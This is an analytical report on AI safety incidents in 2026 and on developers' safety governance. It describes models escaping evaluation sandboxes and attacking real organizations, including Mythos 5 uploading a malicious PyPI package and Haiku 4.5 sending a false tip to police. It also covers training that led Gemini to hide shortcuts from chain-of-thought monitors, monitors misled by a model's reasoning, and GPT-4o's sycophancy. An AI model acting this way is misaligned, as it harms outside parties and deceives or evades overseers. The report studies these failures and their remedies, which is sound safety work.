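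On 19 July, the security alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Limiting the delay to half an hour could have prevented most of this, but only if staff had known what to pause. At first they did not know that the alert came from ExploitGym. OpenAI is building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page.

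Other changes address the causes more directly. OpenAI is adding separate layers of network isolation so that agents can no longer escape through one compromised service. It is also expanding the training that rewards models for recognizing a broken task and stopping. Both changes seem sensible, although the second depends on whether OpenAI can distinguish a model that stops because the task is broken from one that gives up too early.

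OpenAI's most disruptive remedy was to delay its own work. It shut down the research model in July and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. On 26 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that training of Astra, then the company's next model, had stopped for two weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down."

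Accepting a delay is better evidence of changed priorities than a promise, because the company gives something up. But OpenAI accepted this delay after its models had attacked another company and the public knew about it. The 30-minute rule will be harder to follow when an alert is ambiguous, nobody outside has noticed anything, and stopping would interrupt an important run.

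## What Anthropic and Google reported about their own failures

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began searching its own evaluation records for similar cases two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic published several reports between July and October 2026, and its explanation of what had gone wrong changed as it learned more. In October, Google reported a training error after which one of its models more often failed to mention the shortcuts it took.

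### The July diagnosis

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the environments. The models' prompts described the environments as simulations without internet access, but the machines had a live connection.

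- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, but found a real company whose website shared the fictional company's name. In four separate runs, it attacked that company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognized the company as real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 read that the fictional company's developers install a certain Python package, which did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
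- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and to get one it looked for a phone number and money to pay for it. Early in the run, it wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

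Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. In an alignment failure, the model itself tends to act in ways its developers would not want. The company reasoned that the instructions had misled the models, which had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, arguably reasonably. Only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. Anthropic said this might mean that more advanced models behave better, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

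### The connection nobody checked

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It did not elaborate, but presumably each company assumed the other had secured the environment. Neither company checked every route to the internet before the evaluations began or read the logs in real time. The unit error that destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter went uncaught because of a similar gap in checks between Lockheed Martin and JPL.

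Closing the internet connection would almost certainly have prevented all of these break-ins, because the models did not have to defeat any isolation to get online. Reading the logs in real time would also have helped. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th, so a monitor would have had a long time to intervene. Instead, nobody read the logs for months, and the earliest of the three incidents dated from April.

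In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic accepted the broader criticism that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had been expanding its monitoring of AI agents inside the company, but this work had left out evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. For most evaluations, it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

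OpenAI had also left its cybersecurity evaluations outside its chain-of-thought monitoring. One likely reason is that a test range full of fictional companies looks harmless. It was reasonable to assume the tests were low-risk for early models, which could do little damage even if they reached the internet, but the assumption persisted as models became more capable. Anthropic began these evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges, and by 2026 its models could work on one exercise for more than a day.

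Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until the July review. This makes the case against Anthropic's staff weaker than the case against OpenAI's, who had seen agents get around the same restrictions weeks earlier. It also leaves less to learn about how Anthropic's staff made decisions, since nobody seems to have decided to accept the risk.

Anthropic now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each exercise has a solution. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". This is an easy and sensible change, because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. The factual statement would then be false and give the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

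### What Anthropic revised

By the end of August, Anthropic no longer considered the problem purely operational. On 9 September, it published a much longer assessment that revised the incident count and the explanation.

| Question | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases? | Three incidents, six runs | Four incidents, seven runs |
| What kind of failure? | Closer to operational than alignment | Failed isolation and misaligned models |
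| Why did Mythos 5 continue? | It believed the internet was simulated | It read the evidence in favour of continuing and was willing to risk harm |
| Why did the research model stop? | It realized the target was real | Possibly luck, since it continued in most reruns |

Anthropic had used an AI agent for the July search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for an upcoming outside investigation by METR. The missed transcripts recorded a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems.

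According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic was less worried about this model because it had repeatedly tried to abandon the task after finding its target unreachable. The exercise did not let it stop. The attack might not have happened if the model had been able to quit.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the method works, although the researchers already knew what those incidents looked like.

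The most important revision concerned Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled only 1 percent that way during the incident. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies answered a direct question and had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access.

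In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers restarted the model just before it committed to the attack and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead with the attack in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. If the model had attacked mainly because it mistakenly believed its target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

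The model did respond to more explicit information. When one added line stated that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic concluded that the model showed biased reasoning and recklessness, but found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

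Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, are also evidence against the July diagnosis. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, so nobody had overlooked an open connection. The model still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

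Anthropic also looked for a cause in training. By the spring of 2026, it was producing training environments, the tasks in which models earn rewards, faster than it could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. In April, the company froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. The pace of production is the closest thing to schedule pressure in Anthropic's account. But the company paused to make repairs three months before it disclosed any incident, so the pause is better evidence of its priorities than one made under public scrutiny would be.

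To test what flawed training can do, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It had not behaved as badly before this training. OpenAI's review of its own training run lacked this kind of before-and-after comparison. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in these incidents, because the researchers had selected the flawed environments. Anthropic's September analysis found no single root cause, and biased reasoning had not become more common during the training runs it examined.

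Anthropic still holds that proper isolation would have prevented the four incidents. The two diagnoses are compatible, because the open connection let the models out and their tendencies affected what they did next. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time. Newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time, so closing the connection is still necessary.

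### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic reported less serious cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

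On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It filled out a form about unsolved murders on a police website, indicating that it might have information about a case, as reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of this 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found that the submission had been recorded as spam and had never reached an investigator. The Business Times reported that the police called the delay unacceptable.

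The remedy depends on how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip and how much came after. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, while slow reporting calls for a rule about whom to tell and when. In July, the company had contacted the affected organizations three days after identifying the break-ins. The September search offered little reassurance about cases like this one, because Anthropic reported only that it had found nothing else as severe as the break-ins.

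The spam filter limited the harm, but Anthropic had no control over it. The exercise sent a model to random live websites and relied on it to decide which forms not to submit. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a stronger remedy than retraining the model to stop when it meets a restriction, which the company is also doing.

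### When written reasoning is the only evidence

Anthropic's July diagnosis relied heavily on what the models had written. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic assumed the model believed this. In September, the company acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' writing.

Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably did so. But the chain-of-thought monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning that nothing real was at risk misled them too. One monitor flagged 1 percent of actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Whether the monitor would work better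 in practice without the reasoning also depends on how often it would then flag harmless work.

This is single-sensor dependence in the broader sense, since a safety judgement relied on one kind of evidence. MCAS acted because one sensor falsely indicated danger, whereas in the Mythos 5 case the false reading was reassuring, so nothing prompted a monitor to act. The Therac-25's saturated dose chambers also gave falsely reassuring readings.

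Google's error shows how training can make a model's written reasoning falsely reassuring. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), the company described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

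A model can avoid a penalty for shortcuts mentioned in its reasoning either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and the training rewards both. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a large improvement, even though a larger share of the remaining shortcuts went unmentioned. A misleading measure like this is worse than an obviously broken one because it gives people a reason to relax. Google could measure the unmentioned shortcuts only because it had another way to detect them. It gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

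Anthropic has the same policy for the same reason and also broke it by accident. In August, it disclosed that it had trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It traced this to several misconfigurations in code that had grown messy over time, and has since added technical barriers. Both companies knew the danger and tried to avoid it, yet made much the same mistake, which suggests that a policy also needs an automatic check.

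Written reasoning is becoming less dependable even without such errors. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute found that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Recent models also got past a monitor that checked only their actions more often in simulated escapes.

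The practical solution is to use both kinds of monitor and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In the Mythos 5 case, a gap between 1 percent and 50 percent would have been hard to ignore. Two monitors produce more false alarms than one, but an unnecessary pause in an evaluation usually does less harm than a missed attack.

The evidence also has to be independent. Asking a model about its reasoning afterwards adds little if the same bias affects its answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27 percent when researchers described the question as a private note. Editing transcripts and rerunning the model, or examining its internal activity, depends less on what the model reports about itself. But Anthropic's researchers have less experience interpreting the results of these methods, so for now they put more trust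 in written reasoning and follow-up answers, even though that evidence misled them in July.

### What outsiders had noticed

Anthropic and Google deserve credit for publishing failures that outsiders might never have discovered. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the break-ins, and nobody outside Google could see its training error. Anthropic also replaced its first explanation with one that reflected worse on its models. It released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can test that explanation.

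Anthropic called its July review proactive, but began it only after OpenAI's disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute, not Anthropic, first reported the unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies inspecting new software. These defences caught the package but did not reveal that an AI model had uploaded it. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) describes how a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents later identified the package as mlflow-ui.

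Disclosure also makes companies hard to compare, because a developer that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that never looks. The number of published failures is therefore a poor measure of safety, and ranking companies by it would discourage them from searching.

METR agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents independently, but its findings do not appear to have come out by early December. It published two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn, under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted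 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR could still tell readers about the redactions.

The agreement for the incident investigation gives METR more access than it had at OpenAI. It initially runs for eight weeks instead of six days, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. Their testimony matters because the transcripts can help explain why the models attacked real companies, but they can't explain why no one at Anthropic or Irregular checked the connection.

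## How AI developers decide that a model is ready

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 happened during tests. Companies also use tests to decide whether a model is ready for the public, but they seldom publish an account of how they reached a particular decision. OpenAI published one in May 2025, after it released and within days withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT.

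### The GPT-4o update

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

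| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations that could block a release | No reported problem; they mostly covered deliberate misuse |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. Expert testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave good test results more weight than the testers' vague doubts and went ahead with the release. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

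OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night staff changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and then judged the result partly by counting them. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on that measure. CrowdStrike's update checker had a similar flaw, because it relied on the same wrong definition as the update it was checking. The experts' impressions did not depend on users' approval, so they deserved more weight than vague impressions usually do.

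Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, and it does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers usually had doubts, launching was more reasonable than it now appears. But delaying a few days to find out what felt off would have done little harm. The case is good evidence of misplaced trust in a measure, but it is poor evidence of schedule pressure because OpenAI mentions no deadline in its review.

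Before the withdrawal, OpenAI tested its models for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but used the results mostly to track progress. It then promised to block a launch over such problems, or over problems with reliability or personality, even when user trials look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy. The rule would have given the experts' doubts more weight in April, although OpenAI did not specify how strong a doubt must be to block a launch or who can insist on it.

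### Evidence of schedule pressure

The companies' own documents are the most reliable evidence, because the companies had no reason to invent admissions against themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log why the company relaxed its testing timetable in October 2024. Anthropic had required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model, but found that this forced teams to favour frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. The timetable had reduced the quality of safety work, but it was itself a safety rule, and relaxing it left longer gaps between full assessments.

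OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, says that OpenAI could release better models "more often than ever" and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up. This is evidence that the pace of releases increased, but it doesn't show that staff skipped any tests.

Claims about shorter testing times are harder to check. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) described growing competitive pressure to release models quickly and mentioned accusations that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards. To check such an accusation, outsiders would need to know how many days testers had with each model and what they had time to examine. Neither company's framework sets a minimum testing period or requires the company to publish how long testing lasted.

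Outside evaluators can't easily fill this gap. OpenAI commits to outside testing of a model's dangerous capabilities only if it decides a release warrants it, and even then only "when available and feasible". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The public might therefore never learn that an outside test was rushed.

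David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, resigned from the company after three and a half years. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). A spokesperson replied that OpenAI makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

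Robinson saw the release process from inside, but the passages Reuters quotes do not identify a test that OpenAI skipped or a launch it should have delayed. People who resign in protest tend to be more critical than those who stay. OpenAI's reply does not settle the matter, because a company can pause some training runs and still rush some launches.

Robinson's broader objection is to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. In a passage reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale grows with the systems' capabilities. Judging by the GPT-4o update, the practice may be defensible when problems appear quickly and the company can reverse the release. The update's effects became visible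 within two days, and OpenAI could restore the old version in one more day, but it could not undo any harm to people who had acted on the model's advice. An attack on another company's servers is even harder to reverse, which is why Robinson wants safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

Citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the November 2026 Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. With that many sources, the concern is unlikely to come from one disgruntled team, but readers cannot tell what the sources' jobs were or how much they knew. Their fears are also not evidence that a deadline is shortening safety work, because the models were still unreleased and the companies may have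 been holding dangerous ones back. But keeping a model inside the company only partly protects the public, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

This evidence makes schedule pressure at OpenAI likely, but it doesn't connect that pressure to a particular omission that caused harm. The investigators of the Mars losses could make that connection because they had budgets, staffing records and test plans.

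### Relying on an earlier model's safety evidence

AI developers often cannot repeat every test for each new model. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both accept some of the evidence from earlier models when they assess a new one.

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines a High level, at which the capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical level, at which it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

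Every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release goes through this process. An incremental update goes through it only if its capability has increased unexpectedly and significantly. If a model fell below the High level, versions that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning or compressing it ordinarily need no extra safety measures. OpenAI also expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because the existing ones carry over.

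Anthropic publishes an overall risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses the risks of a newly released model separately only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed publicly. It has a similar rule for models it uses only internally.

How far this reuse is sound depends on what the evidence is about.

| Earlier finding | When a new model can rely on it | How it can fail |
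|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak to help with a dangerous task | The new model is no better at that task, and nobody has found better ways to use either model | General scores hide a large gain in one skill |
| A separate filter blocks dangerous requests | The filter is switched on and the new model's requests and answers resemble the old ones | Staff run the model without the filter |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Testers have confirmed that the refusals survived the new training | New training weakens them |
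| The model behaves well | Seldom, without new tests of behaviour | New training changes its behaviour, as with GPT-4o |

Test results carry over best from one model to another when they show what a model can't do. If a stronger model could not complete a task, a weaker one probably can't either. But OpenAI treats each capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find ways to improve the same model's performance. A result can therefore become out of date even if the model has not changed.

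Exempting an update unless its capability has risen significantly is also somewhat circular, because staff need tests to know whether it has. Quick general tests may be enough when a model is far below a dangerous level, but they are much less reassuring when it is close. As with Ariane 5, someone has to check that the reason for an old exemption still applies.

Behaviour carries over least reliably from one version of a model to the next. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, though OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have been little help, because flattery was not among the risks it tracked. OpenAI had removed persuasion from those risks ten days earlier, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that other policies could deal with it. The removal probably made no difference, since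 the update would have been unlikely to meet the old threshold for persuasion.

Tests of a public model with safeguards are poor evidence of how the same model will behave when a company runs it internally without them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that published evaluations may not represent the settings in which companies use their models. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports Chan's view that running models internally without safeguards may have contributed to recent incidents, though Chan did not name a case. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that the models in the incidents they disclosed in July lacked protections that the public versions had.

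Brundage and colleagues propose attaching explicit assumptions to each audit finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when an important assumption stops being true. A developer could do the same with its own test results. For example, it could record that a result holds only while the model has no internet access, and repeat the test when someone connects it.

### Who applies the rules and can waive them

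Each AI developer writes its own framework, tests its models against it and decides whether the results are good enough. Boeing employees similarly approved parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, but they applied rules that the FAA had written.

| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Anthropic, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence? | An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders |
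| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy |
| Who can check the decision? | The board, which can reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body; both must approve if the case relies heavily on risks from rivals |
| When must outsiders review it? | Never automatically | When a model can automate AI research and the public report omits important evidence, or when the trust asks |
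| Who approves changes to the policy? | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the group | The board, after consulting the trust |

OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the advisory group. A slow committee therefore can't block a release indefinitely, but the people with the most relevant expertise have no veto. Anthropic gives people outside management somewhat more influence, though its chief executive still makes most decisions. The outside review it commissions about once a year examines whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right.

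In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced stricter controls and a forthcoming revision of the framework. It reported that some work on Astra already met the new requirements, while much of the rest remained paused.

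Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether evidence that a model "may" be Critical is enough to require a halt, and whether the new controls were the safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for its answers to both questions, but no outside body had to agree with them. The framework still seems to have had some effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing, and that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

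### Rules that depend on competitors

The April 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The conditions are real limits, although OpenAI decides whether it has met most of them.

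OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for misuse, because refusing to help a criminal prevents less harm if the criminal can get the same help elsewhere. It makes much less sense for harm that models cause on their own initiative, which the clause also covers, because a rival's uncontrolled agents do not make OpenAI's agents any less dangerous.

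In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped its safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

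A simple calculation shows when Anthropic's argument holds. Suppose that four companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, an invented figure. The combined risk is about 3.9 percent. If one company stops and the others become no more dangerous, the combined risk falls to about 3.0 percent. Each remaining company's risk would have to rise by about a third to cancel that benefit. If the company that stopped had been ten times safer than the others, a rise of only about 3 percent in each remaining company's risk would be enough. The argument is therefore much stronger for a company that is safer than its rivals, which is the claim outsiders are least able to check.

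Anthropic's new policy still contains commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development of a model that can automate AI research if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' protections if all those with such models have strong safety measures. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations. These commitments mostly require stronger safeguards when rivals are careful or far behind, whereas OpenAI's clause allows weaker ones when a rival is careless. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of the protections already in place.

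Clauses tied to competitors count towards normalization of deviance under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose. But other changes suggest the opposite. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewer.

### Audits and incident reports

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check developers' safety claims as accountants check their finances. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors at the lower levels depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system, while those at the higher levels rely less on its word and examine the whole organization, including how it makes safety decisions.

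The best current practice reaches only AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend that the most advanced developers move soon to AAL-2, where auditors get more access to private information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors cannot yet carry out audits at the top two levels. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

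An AAL-2 audit might have exposed the gaps in monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic before July, since an auditor examining the whole company would have reason to ask which activities nobody was watching. It is less certain that the auditor would have asked about evaluations, which both companies had overlooked. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that already assess AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. The proposal does address the risk that auditors become too friendly with their clients. It includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and clients, and a non-profit body to oversee auditors under government-approved standards.

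California and the European Union already require AI developers to report some incidents. As passed in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. They have 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm.

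These deadlines help only after a company has noticed an incident. OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, and Anthropic took months to discover its break-ins. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, where these attacks began. California's definition of an incident also focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody. Companies have some discretion over whether to disclose other incidents. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it.

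California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes some of their promises enforceable. This could discourage companies from breaking commitments, but also from making ambitious ones. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its legal duties in California and the EU, and Anthropic also covers such requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce the promises that attract the most public attention.

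No public body appears able to investigate an AI incident as the NTSB investigates a plane crash. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, but its purpose is to enforce the law. An independent board would be most useful for answering questions that company reports have left open, such as why OpenAI's staff restarted their evaluations on 7 July.

### Evidence that companies do slow down

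OpenAI has given up time and computing power for safety. It paused training for two weeks that summer and, as Gioino reports, again in September 2026 after another escape. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) adds that the company delayed a model's release over safety concerns. These actions are hard to reconcile with the view that the release schedule always takes priority.

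The two training pauses were limited, however. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stresses that "pacing", OpenAI's word for its new approach, did not mean a freeze on development. They also followed serious incidents, when the case for stopping was unusually strong.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI postponed its plan to sell shares to the public, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). A company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down until it acts on that call. Amodei and Altman, who do the most to set the current pace, also admitted that it is too fast, which supports Robinson's criticism more than it rebuts it.

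OpenAI's pauses weaken one argument for making safety rules depend on what competitors do. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI did so for two weeks without that help. Two weeks is too short to show what a company would lose by stopping for a year, but it shows that a developer can act alone when it thinks the danger is serious enough.
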